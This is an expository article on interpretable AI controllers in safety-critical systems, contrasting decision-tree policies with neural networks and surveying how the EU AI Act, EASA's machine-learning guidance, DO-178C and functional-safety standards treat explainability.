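# Explainable AI-based controllers and the demand for interpretable control policies in safety-critical systems

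## Controllers, policies and what it means to explain one

An AI-based controller is a rule, produced by machine learning or automatic computation, that determines from moment to moment what a machine does. Such a rule can brake a car, heat a building or steer one aircraft away from another. Some of these machines are safety-critical systems, meaning that a failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. For these systems, engineers and regulators often want a controller whose decisions a person can understand, in addition to good test results. One popular approach is to write the controller as a decision tree, a nested series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. How much the tree helps depends on whether it runs the machine or only describes the controller that does, who reads it, and what they need to find out.

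### The loop, the state and the policy

Every controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the condition of the machine and its surroundings, the controller picks an action, the action changes the condition, and the sensors measure again. *Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019) uses a car as its example. The controller measures the speed and adjusts the throttle, and because it keeps measuring, it can hold the speed on a hill without any information about the slope.

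Collision avoidance systems on airliners run on the same loop, with far more at stake. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a surveillance module that tracks nearby aircraft and a second module that judges whether a collision is imminent. The system then issues an advisory, such as to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or faster. The pilot flies the manoeuvre, the aircraft's relative positions change, and the cycle starts again. Most of this happens in the last minute before a possible collision.

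The state is the set of facts the controller uses to choose an action. For a car following another car, three numbers may be enough: its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. A policy assigns an action to each state. Control engineers tend to say "controller" where machine-learning researchers say "policy", and the two words mean the same thing here. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a program that turns computed controllers into decision trees, uses a slightly wider definition. Its controller is a map C: S → 2^A, which assigns to each state in S a non-empty set of actions from A. If any of those sets has more than one action, the controller is permissive, and a driver or a second criterion such as fuel use can make the final choice. Reducing each set to a single action is called determinization. It usually makes the tree smaller,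 but it removes some of that choice.

Most automatic methods describe the task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines an MDP by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts its policy π to collect as much total reward as it can. The value V(s) is the total reward expected from state s onward under the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the total expected if the controller first takes action a and then follows the policy. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[Q(s′, π(s′))], where R is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, E the average over possible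 next states, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), ACAS X, the newer family of aircraft collision avoidance systems, computes a Q-value for every possible advisory in the current state and issues the advisory with the highest one. If "climb" and "descend" have almost the same Q-value, choosing the wrong one does little harm, but if the values are far apart, it may be catastrophic.

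### Three forms of the same rule

Engineers usually receive a computed policy as a look-up table with one line for each state. The whole table is too long for anyone to survey, though anyone can check a single line. In the work of Ashok and colleagues, the table for the full version of the car-following problem has about 300,000 lines and takes up 418 megabytes, while the small processors built into machines may have a few kilobytes of memory.

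A neural network stores the policy in the numerical weights of many connected units. Julian (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained networks to approximate the very large tables used in the ACAS X approach and cut the storage by a factor of 1,000. This makes the policy harder to read, because no single weight corresponds to a rule that a person would recognise. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, point out that the networks behind recent multi-agent systems have thousands to millions of such parameters.

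The third form is the decision tree. *dtControl* (2020), which introduced the first version of the tree-building program, reports that a controller stored as a tree is more compact and explainable than one stored as a look-up table. Trees also compare well with binary decision diagrams, a graph format that breaks every number into bits.

So how opaque a policy is depends partly on how it is represented. Decisions that are unreadable as a table can be readable as a tree, but only if they have some regularity. If every state called for a different action, a tree would need a leaf for every state and would be no easier to read than the table.

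### A tree worked by hand

Ashok and colleagues give a small example from the car-following problem. The state consists of our car's speed v_o, the front car's speed v_f and the distance d between them. Our car can decelerate, stay in neutral or accelerate. Suppose both cars drive at speed 4 and the distance is 10.

1. The root of the tree holds the test v_o > 0. Our car is moving, so the answer is yes.
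2. The yes-branch leads to the test v_f > 4. The front car drives at exactly 4, so the answer is no.
3. The no-branch ends in a leaf with the label {dec, neu}. Our car may decelerate or stay in neutral, and it may not accelerate.

(The paper's next sentence lists accelerating as allowed too, a slip that contradicts its own leaf.)

Engineers call each such test a predicate. Two predicates determined the result, and neither tested the distance, so a gap of 5 or 50 would have led to the same leaf. A reader can see which facts ruled out accelerating, and that a faster car in front would have led to a different branch. The tree does not show why the threshold is 4, or why decelerating and coasting prevent a crash. That justification has to come from the equations of motion or from a proof.

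### Readable policies and explanations after the fact

An interpretable policy is one that a person can read and follow directly, like the tree above. A post hoc explanation is a separate account of a policy's behaviour, produced afterwards. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining systems that pursue several objectives at once, makes the usual distinction between intrinsic methods, which restrict the model from the start to structures that people can understand, and post hoc methods, which apply a second method to interpret a complex model.

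Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the whole behaviour. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example of each: a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the state that contributed to one action, and a decision tree that imitates an entire opaque policy. The tree can also provide local explanations, because the path to a leaf accounts for one decision.

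The usual criterion for "readable" is simulatability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asks whether a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. For decision trees, he distinguishes the size of the whole tree from the length of a single path, since the number of nodes can grow much faster than path length. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, but no decision takes more than ten tests, so someone could follow one path in about a minute without understanding the whole tree. Lipton therefore declines to call trees interpretable as a class, and he adds that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

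Researchers mostly deal with this by limiting size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its standard trees, and Milani and colleagues stop at depth 6, which allows up to 64 leaves. Kohler and colleagues object that some earlier methods return policies that are transparent step by step but have too many rules to count as interpretable. All of these limits substitute for testing people directly. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did test people, by asking survey participants multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counting the correct answers. It also notes that no agreed protocol exists, so claims of simulatability may rest on quite different tests, or on no test at all.

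*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) loosely defines fidelity as how faithful an explanation is to the model's true prediction. A stricter definition for controllers is the share of states, within a stated set, in which the simpler model chooses the same action as the original. A fidelity of 99% over 10,000 states still leaves 100 disagreements, and if the sample comes from quiet motorway driving, the figure reveals almost nothing about emergency braking. Fidelity also differs from performance. A decision tree can often choose different actions from the original and drive just as well, because many choices hardly matter, but a single different choice can also cause a crash.

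### Replacement trees and surrogate trees

An engineer can train a small decision tree to imitate a neural network, a procedure known as distillation, and then use the same tree in either of two ways. A replacement tree takes over from the network as the machine's controller. A surrogate tree only describes the network in a report, while the network stays in control.

When a tree replaces the original controller, any error in the tree affects the machine's behaviour. If one leaf has the wrong label, the car brakes at the wrong moment, and how faithfully the tree copied the original controller matters little. But an inspector can read in the tree what the machine will do, and a proof about the tree holds for the deployed controller, within the limits of the model. A surrogate tree only explains the network, so an error in it misleads the reader without changing what the machine does. Post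 hoc methods are attractive because, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they usually keep the accuracy of the original model intact. However, a proof about a surrogate does not carry over to the network unless one can also bound every disagreement between the two. The distinction stops mattering only when the tree reproduces the original exactly for every state, which the program of Ashok and colleagues can achieve when it starts from a finite table.

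The literature's terms do not consistently distinguish the two roles. Saulières classifies the trees of Milani and colleagues as a "surrogate model" because they imitate an existing opaque policy. But Milani and colleagues state that they want to deploy the trees instead of the expert networks, so for safety purposes the trees are replacements. A claim that a controller "has been explained with a decision tree" is therefore incomplete unless we also know which model sends the commands.

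### Who asks, and what for

The design engineer wants to find mistakes and to change the rule without unexpected effects. This requires a global view, since a mistake can be in any branch. Ashok and colleagues report that one of their trees was clear enough to expose a bug in the original model. But readable rules do not guarantee predictable changes, because an engineer can understand each rule without knowing how they all behave together in traffic. TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large airliners must carry today, consists of numerous hand-written if-then rules, and Katz and colleagues report that any change to them can shift the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to foresee.

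A certifying authority needs grounds to believe that the controller is safe in the situations it will meet. Katz and colleagues describe validating aircraft systems over a wide range of scenarios and edge cases. The authority might also rely on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a stated property in every state the proof covers. Neither method strictly requires a policy that a human can read, so the authority's need for an interpretable policy is the most open to dispute.

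TCAS works on the assumption that a pilot responds five seconds after an advisory, and Katz and colleagues emphasise that manoeuvres must be simple enough to understand and carry out under stress. A pilot with so little time needs a clear instruction, and a tree with 64 leaves would be a hindrance. Before or after the flight, there is time for other questions. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* cites a typical one: why this action and not that one?

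An accident investigator can spend months examining one past decision. A local explanation may be enough, provided it matches what the deployed controller computed from the recorded sensor data. A surrogate tree is least suited to this task, because accidents tend to happen in unusual states, where a tree with high average fidelity may still differ from the controller.

The last person to consider is the one affected, such as a pedestrian or passenger who had no part in choosing the controller. In discussing European proposals for a right to explanation, Lipton argues that such an explanation is useful only if it gives clear, falsifiable reasoning and some way to contest the decision. A picture of a decision tree meets the first condition at best. Whether the law grants a right to an explanation when a machine brakes too late is a separate question.

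Several kinds of evidence bear on whether interpretable policies serve these people, and none can replace another. Official documents establish what someone must do. Arguments can show what would follow if people had a good explanation. Formal results hold for every state of a model, but only for the model. Simulations measure how well a decision tree controls a simulated machine, but researchers have to test the tree with people to learn whether anyone understands it. The only evidence of what happens after installation comes from engineering practice, including accidents.

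## What laws, regulators and standards ask for

Official texts differ in legal force. An EU regulation binds companies directly from its dates of application. A proposed rule binds nobody until the authority adopts it, and guidance only describes what the authority expects to see from applicants. Technical standards are voluntary on paper, but companies can hardly avoid one that an authority accepts as the normal way to show compliance, as aviation authorities do with the software standard DO-178C. It also matters whom a text addresses, because the company that builds a controller, the organisation that runs it and the person it injures have different duties and rights.

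### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the broadest of these laws. Its main technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A controller can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that needs an independent assessment under EU product law, or if it belongs to an area listed in Annex III of the Act, such as critical infrastructure.

Article 13 covers transparency towards deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as a utility that runs a learned controller as a safety component of its heating network. The provider, who develops the system or markets it under its own name, must make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. "Where applicable",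 these instructions describe what the system can do to help explain its output, which allows for systems that have no such ability. To interpret the output, the utility's staff need to know what a command to lower the pressure means and when to distrust it, but the article does not require that anyone can follow the calculation behind the command.

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it runs. The provider must enable them to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, resist trusting it automatically, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. For interpretation, the article refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", which could include a saliency map or a readable policy. Neither would let a person check each command of a controller that acts ten times a second, and Article 14 allows for this by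 making the oversight proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

Neither article applies yet. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for regulated products, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the Annex III areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

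Only Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person, such as a customer whose bank refuses a loan, can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the article excludes critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III), which covers safety components in the management of road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A household that loses its heating because a learned safety controller shut a valve therefore cannot invoke Article 86.

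The Act's duties do not apply directly to most vehicles. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by the laws listed in Section B of Annex I, which include those on motor vehicles, rail and marine equipment. Most of these articles require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes later rules under the sector's own law. (In the 2024 text, machinery and medical devices are in Section A, where the Act applies in full.) For aviation, this requirement is in Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains in a conference paper (EASA (2026)). Section B's aviation entry is worded for drones, but Article 108 also covers airworthiness and air traffic management.

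Sector lawmakers must take into account the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, which include Articles 13 and 14 but not the right to an explanation in Article 86. That right applies only to Annex III systems, so the Act does not give it to a pedestrian hit by a car with a learned braking controller. Nobody has instructed vehicle lawmakers to create such a right either.

The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. This right will seldom cover a braking controller that works from speeds and distances, because it applies only when personal data are used to decide something about a person. Lawyers long disputed whether it amounts to a right to an explanation. Loredan (2026) writes in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* that the EU's Court of Justice arguably confirmed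 such a right in its 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula, or a description of every step of the procedure, would not be concise and intelligible enough. A printout of a decision tree with a thousand leaves would presumably fail for the same reason.

### What EASA wants explained, and to whom

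The aviation regulator EASA, which approves aircraft designs in the EU, has set out its demand for explanations in detail. Its 283-page concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02, was published in March 2024. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives that "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", and says it does not guarantee approval. The paper still has some practical weight because the agency can refer to it in the documents of a particular certification project.

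The paper sorts applications by how much authority the machine has. At Level 1, the system informs or advises a person, who then acts. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions under the full oversight of a person who can override it. Issue 02 left Level 3 systems, which act with remote monitoring or with nobody involved, for a later issue. It also deferred reinforcement learning, the technique behind many of the controllers in the research literature.

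EASA's Issue 02 also limits how critical an application may be. Aviation engineers grade equipment by the harm its failure could cause, with A for catastrophic failures and B for hazardous ones. For systems trained on labelled examples, EASA will at first accept no machine-learning component that needs grade A or B. Its stated reasons are limited experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. A learned controller whose failure could destroy the aircraft is therefore ineligible, however well its makers can explain it.

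EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators, who want to see the inner workings in depth, from pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff, who need explanations they can use in their work. EASA derives nineteen objectives from this distinction, all of which apply to the company seeking approval (the applicant).

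| Objectives | What the applicant should do | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | List everyone other than end users who needs explanations, describe what they need, and document the methods that provide it | Engineers, authorities, investigators |
| EXP-04 to EXP-07 | Give the system a measure of confidence in its outputs, and monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits | Mainly the same group, with results also passed to end users |
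| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Record the monitoring results and the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards | Safety staff, investigators |
| EXP-10 to EXP-13 | Work out which outputs need an explanation, and make it clear, relevant and suitably detailed | End users |
| EXP-14 to EXP-16 | Let users adjust the detail where the system allows it, decide when explanations appear, and offer more on request | End users |
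| EXP-17 | Ensure that each explanation is valid | End users |
| EXP-18 and EXP-19 | Train users to handle warnings from the monitoring, and tell them about unsafe operating conditions | End users |

Eight of the nineteen objectives (EXP-04 to EXP-09, EXP-18 and EXP-19) concern confidence measures, monitoring, recording and warnings. A manufacturer could meet all eight with a neural network that nobody can interpret. For accident investigation, EASA expects the recorded data to be enough to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs, show where communication between the crew and the system broke down, and identify unexpected behaviour. On an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash. The recorded data do not explain why the controller produced an output, although an investigator who has the exact inputs can rerun the same controller and study it.

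The first three objectives come closest to a demand for a readable model. The needs they identify should include at least a stronger link between input and output, the detection of leftover bias, and the absence of unintended behaviour. EASA allows explanations of the whole model or of single outputs, and leaves the choice of method to the applicant. Its examples come from image recognition: pictures of what a network's filters respond to, inputs that activate a unit most strongly, saliency maps, and simple local approximations. The list, which EASA calls illustrative, does not include decision trees. A small decision tree used as the controller would meet the need for a stronger link between input and output well.

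EASA also puts explanation second to evidence that the system works. This evidence, which it calls learning assurance, consists of planned steps to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well on data it has not seen. EASA considers explainability impractical without the confidence these steps provide. One of the four main parts of its paper covers safety risk mitigation, on the assumption that developers "may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'" far enough and will have to control the remaining risk by other means. This implies that EASA does not consider readable models indispensable.

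The objectives for end users mostly concern how much to explain and when. A long explanation in an emergency is useless if the pilot cannot take it in, but a very short one may leave the pilot unable to judge the system's action. EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations in time-critical situations, so they can come afterwards. However, the system should announce some actions to the crew in advance, such as lowering the undercarriage by itself, because this affects how the aircraft flies. EASA also counts what pilots learned in training as "latent explainability", since they can use it to work out why the system acted as it did. It does not use trust as the measure of success, because an explanation that warns of a malfunction will rightly lower the user's trust.

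EASA considers an explanation relevant if the user can judge from it whether the decision was appropriate. Its paper suggests six things an explanation could include: the goal of the action, the assumptions and context used in training, the steps of reasoning, the circumstances the system considered, any trade-off between safety, operations and cost, and the sources of the data. A path through a decision tree provides the steps and some of the circumstances, but the designers would have to add the rest. For instance, the car-following tree from Ashok and colleagues does not show that the goal is to avoid a collision, or which sensor measured the front car's speed.

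EXP-17, on the validity of explanations, is a single sentence, and EASA suggests no way to comply with it. Validity is the main difficulty for a surrogate tree or a saliency map, but a replacement tree achieves it almost automatically, because the path the user sees is the computation that produced the action. EASA's paper also addresses a related problem, the use of learned models, also called surrogates, in place of slow physics simulations. If such a model only aids design, the detailed simulation can still supply the official results. If it replaces the simulation completely, its accuracy has to match the credibility of the original, or the applicant must compensate for the difference. EASA wrote this for structural and similar analyses, but the same reasoning fits a tree that replaces a neural controller.

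### From guidance to rules

EASA began to turn this guidance into regulation on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA's page on the proposal, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which includes Articles 13 and 14. Slides by EASA's representative in Southeast Asia (Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*) show how the agency matched its earlier ethics objectives to individual articles of the Act and moved the ethics objective on interaction with the AI to the explainability objectives.

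Some limits from the concept paper reappear in the proposal. In *Navigating the Runway*, EASA told the trade magazine Halldale that the framework will at first restrict how critical AI systems may be, and that it will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Developers would have to train an updated model offline and introduce it through a documented change. The ban on learning in operation also matters for readable policies, because an inspector's reading of a decision tree is valid only while the tree stays the same.

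The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, asked for more in the same article, calling systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Of the positions in the European aviation debate described here, this is the closest to a demand for interpretable controllers. However, the association is an interest group, and an opaque system with very good records might also count as "understood or tracked".

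The proposal is not yet law. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will then apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. According to EASA's terms of reference, the work may affect many rules, from pilot and controller licensing to air traffic management and aerodromes.

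On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications, in which the human user may be far away or absent (EASA, 2026). It is the last concept paper planned under the agency's current roadmap. Issue 02 had already noted that if no end user remains at Level 3, nobody needs an explanation during operation. Engineers, authorities and investigators still need explanations at other times, so the emphasis shifts towards explaining the whole model and keeping good records.

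mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes how EASA separates symbolic AI from traditional rule-based programs. In a traditional program, people wrote every rule and can trace it, whereas a symbolic system has a reasoning engine that draws its own inferences from an explicit base of rules and knowledge. A decision tree that an algorithm computed from a controller's look-up table fits neither description well, because nobody wrote its rules by hand and nothing draws inferences when it runs. A tree trained to imitate a neural network is easier to classify because it is a product of machine learning, so EASA's limits on machine learning would seem to apply to it however readable it is.

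The program that builds the tree may not need its own approval. EASA suggests in its 2026 conference paper that an AI-based tool may need none if its outputs are fully and independently verified, but does need approval if people rely on its unverified output. When a controller starts out as a finite table, a separate program can compare the finished tree with the table line by line. No such simple check exists for a tree distilled from a neural network over a continuous range of speeds and distances.

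### Why learned controllers fit DO-178C badly

EASA needed a separate approach for machine learning because the existing one depends on people having written the software. Manufacturers use the standard DO-178C, which EUROCAE publishes in Europe as ED-12C, to show that airborne software is fit for approval. Engineers derive software requirements from the system's requirements, refine them until they are detailed enough to program, and then write the code. They document the links in both directions, so a reviewer can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves, or a requirement to its code and tests. The reviewer can then see that nothing is missing and that the program contains no unrequested functions.

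Tests based on the requirements must then exercise the structure of the code. At the strictest level, testers must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. If some code never runs in these tests, the engineers have to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code should not be there.

Tracing code to requirements and measuring test coverage provide almost no useful evidence about a neural network controller. The program that runs the network is short and repeatedly multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function. A reviewer can trace its lines to a requirement to evaluate the network, but the controller's behaviour is in the weights, and no requirement states what any one weight should be. Almost any input runs almost all the code, so a few tests can cover every line and leave nearly all of the controller's behaviour unexamined.

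If engineers replace the network with a decision tree, they recover part of this evidence. Each predicate becomes a condition in the code, so the tests have to cover every branch, and a reviewer can compare each leaf with a safety requirement. However, an algorithm chose the thresholds in the car-following tree, so a reviewer cannot trace them to any requirement.

EASA's 2026 paper notes that it may be difficult to fully describe the behaviour of a system trained on data by passing requirements down from level to level. The UK CAA's consultation document *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, which refers to specifications for smaller aeroplanes, calls the current rules inadequate.

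EASA's substitute is to control the data and the conditions of use. The applicant defines an operational domain, the set of conditions the system must handle, and shows that the training data represent it. The essay by mefby reports that Proposed Issue 03 calls this domain a "proxy" for traceability. The developer shows that an output occurred within the declared conditions, rather than which requirement led to it. This is weaker evidence about any single decision and is hard to assemble in practice. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems* (2026) points to limited guidance on how to get from the whole system's operational domain to the learned component's, and then to the network itself. It names traceability between these steps as a key remaining challenge.

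An industry standard should eventually fill in some of the details. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has worked on the problem since 2019 and is drafting a process standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. In December 2024, SAE expected the committee to finish it in 2025 (EUROCAE, 2024). The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and slides from that month gave a target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate analysis of what it lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, is due on 30 June 2027. Manufacturers who want to certify such a controller will therefore have to wait longer for an agreed method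 than those who train on labelled examples.

### Cars, medical devices and functional safety

Rules for automated driving rely more on documents and recordings than on explanations to the driver. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and take over the driving for a time. It binds manufacturers in countries that apply it. To get approval, a manufacturer must give the authority a simple explanation of the system's functions and control strategies, a safety analysis and test evidence. The car must also record certain events with a time stamp, such as when the system is switched on, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre.

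This explanation covers strategy. A manufacturer can describe how the car keeps its distance and when it hands back control without revealing how a learned component turns camera images into position estimates. The recorder logs what happened and in what order. If the car braked too late, the record may show when an emergency manoeuvre started, but not why it didn't start half a second earlier. EASA's recording objective goes further by calling for a full sequence of inputs and outputs.

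In 2021 the American, Canadian and British regulators jointly published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One covers how well the human and the AI perform as a team, and mentions "human interpretability of the model outputs". In 2024 the same regulators added principles on transparency, which they define as clearly communicating appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, its performance and, "when available", its logic. They therefore assume that the logic will sometimes be unavailable. Both documents are guidance and create no new duties.

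In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain programs that advise health professionals from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the program. Making that basis open to review can therefore help a developer avoid device regulation. The exclusion covers only advice to a person, so a controller cannot qualify. A pump that measures blood sugar and doses insulin by itself remains a device, even if its entire policy is short and easy to understand.

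Functional safety standards cover electronic systems that protect people from machines and industrial plants. The basic one, IEC 61508, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4 and is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Its 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4, which means an engineer who uses it has to justify the choice. The entry predates current learned controllers and makes no exception for interpretable models.

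ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is more permissive and, as a technical report, contains no requirements. It divides AI technologies into three classes based on whether existing safety standards can handle them, additional methods are needed, or no known methods are sufficient. It treats transparency and explainability as one consideration among several. A small decision tree with a fixed structure would be a natural candidate for the first class, although its designers would still have to show that its actions are safe.

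ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, is a voluntary international technical specification devoted specifically to explainability. *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025), a description by the standards seller iTeh Standards, presents it as useful both to developers who build interpretability into a model and to those who add an explanation method afterwards. The specification leaves the choice between these approaches to the developer.

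### Is explainability "legally binding"?

Technical papers on learned control sometimes make stronger claims about the law. One from 2025 uses the phrase "legally binding explainability" and relies on three documents that were never binding: a 2019 European ethics guideline, a draft by the American standards institute NIST, and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. An expert group wrote the guideline for voluntary use. NIST does not regulate AI, and its draft imposed no duties. The adopted AI Act had replaced the 2021 proposal and was already in force by 2025.

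From December 2027, the adopted Act will require providers in the Annex III areas to make outputs interpretable for deployers. This could reasonably be called a legal duty of explainability in a loose sense, and it will cover learned safety components in electricity or heating networks. But the Act does not establish such a duty for most safety-critical controllers. For cars, trains and aircraft, any duty depends on how sector lawmakers act on the instruction to take Articles 13 and 14 into account. According to a 2026 paper, explainability may become a legal requirement. That is about right for aircraft, where EASA's proposal is pending, but too cautious for the Annex III areas, where the requirement has already been adopted.

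Ideas from voluntary texts can become conditions of approval over time, which may be one source of the confusion. EASA, for example, built the first part of its trustworthiness framework on the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and is now converting its own guidance into detailed specifications. But such ideas first go through several rounds of drafting and comment, and the resulting rules may be narrower than the experts intended.

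The laws, proposals and standards discussed here call for information that suits the user, outputs that an operator can interpret, records that an investigator can analyse, and evidence that the system works within stated limits. None of them requires the controller itself to be interpretable. EASA's 2026 paper states that the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context". A company can try to meet that criterion with a decision tree that runs the machine, or with a neural network supplemented by monitors, recordings and post hoc explanations.

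The tree has practical advantages under several of these texts. It makes a valid explanation easier to guarantee under EXP-17 and makes the test coverage required by DO-178C more meaningful. But a controller gets almost no formal credit for being readable. EASA's limit on criticality applies to machine learning whether or not the model is readable, IEC 61508 has no exception for small models, and the exclusion in the Cures Act does not cover machines that act by themselves. The law does not yet require interpretable policies, so any case for requiring them has to rest on what they contribute to safety.

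## The arguments for interpretable policies and the case for verification instead

Researchers and engineers often make five arguments for interpretable policies. They say that someone who can read a policy will find its faults, approve it on better grounds, change it safely, take over from it at the right moment, or trace the harm it causes to a responsible person. The main rival view is that engineers can prove a controller safe without anyone understanding it.

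### Finding faults by reading

Paleja, Niu and colleagues, in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, train decision trees to drive simulated cars and argue that people should be able to inspect a policy before deploying it. The argument has three premises: that tests reach only some of the states a machine can get into, that a readable policy shows every rule, including those no test has triggered, and that a competent reader will recognise a wrong rule. If all three are true, reading can find faults that tests miss.

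The premise about tests is hard to dispute, because a car-following controller with three inputs has a million states even if each input takes only a hundred values. The premise about recognition is weaker. Most engineers would notice a leaf that makes the car accelerate towards a close obstacle, but they could easily miss a threshold of 4 that should have been 4.5. Ashok and colleagues found a bug with a tree, which shows that reading can work, although more testing might have found the bug too.

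Warnings from outside control engineering have the same gap. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) mentions pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) criticises Google for replacing the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. An interpretable model might have prevented such errors, but checking the models against measured pollution might have prevented them too.

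### Grounds for approval

A certifying authority has to judge how a controller will behave in conditions that nobody has tested. According to the second argument, test results cannot justify that judgement without an account of why the controller acts as it does, so the authority needs a policy it can read. The European Cockpit Association's position is close to this view.

The argument for interpretable policies assumes that only an explanation can give the authority a reason to believe that a controller is safe. Collins Aerospace shares the concern about untested conditions, but wants mathematical tools to help check trained models for correctness and robustness. It considers such checks a crucial step towards showing that the models contain no unintended functions. The company contributed a test problem to a yearly contest for verification programs, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues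 (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A proof gives the authority a reason to believe that the controller is safe, even though it doesn't explain why the controller chooses one action over another.

### Changing the rule later

Engineers have to update controllers when sensors, traffic or regulations change. If they can read the policy, they can alter a single branch, whereas retraining a neural network may change its behaviour anywhere. Kohler and colleagues had this maintenance argument in mind when they called their tree policies "editable".

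Rudin supports this argument from her experience on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, with data that included cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The significant gains came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and discovering false assumptions about how the data had arisen.

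That team made predictions offline and had time for several rounds of correction. In a control loop, editing one leaf changes which states the machine visits next, and so how often the controller uses the other leaves. The effects of changing TCAS's rules are hard to predict, even though the rules are readable. A readable controller is easier to edit, but the engineer still has to test or verify the whole controller again.

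### Stepping in, and answering for harm

A person can override a controller sensibly only if they can predict when it will do something wrong. Supporters of interpretable policies add that reading the policy makes such predictions possible.

Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program used in the US justice system to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to add that factor themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the program leaves it out. With a transparent model, they could see this directly.

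In an emergency, however, operators have to rely on understanding they gained earlier, through training or experience. A driver who has used the same cruise control for a year can predict its behaviour well without ever seeing its rule. A few guaranteed behaviours, such as "it never reports a clear path when another aircraft is close and on a collision course", might help a pilot more than the full policy. Operators need predictability, but it takes experiments with operators to show that reading a tree provides it.

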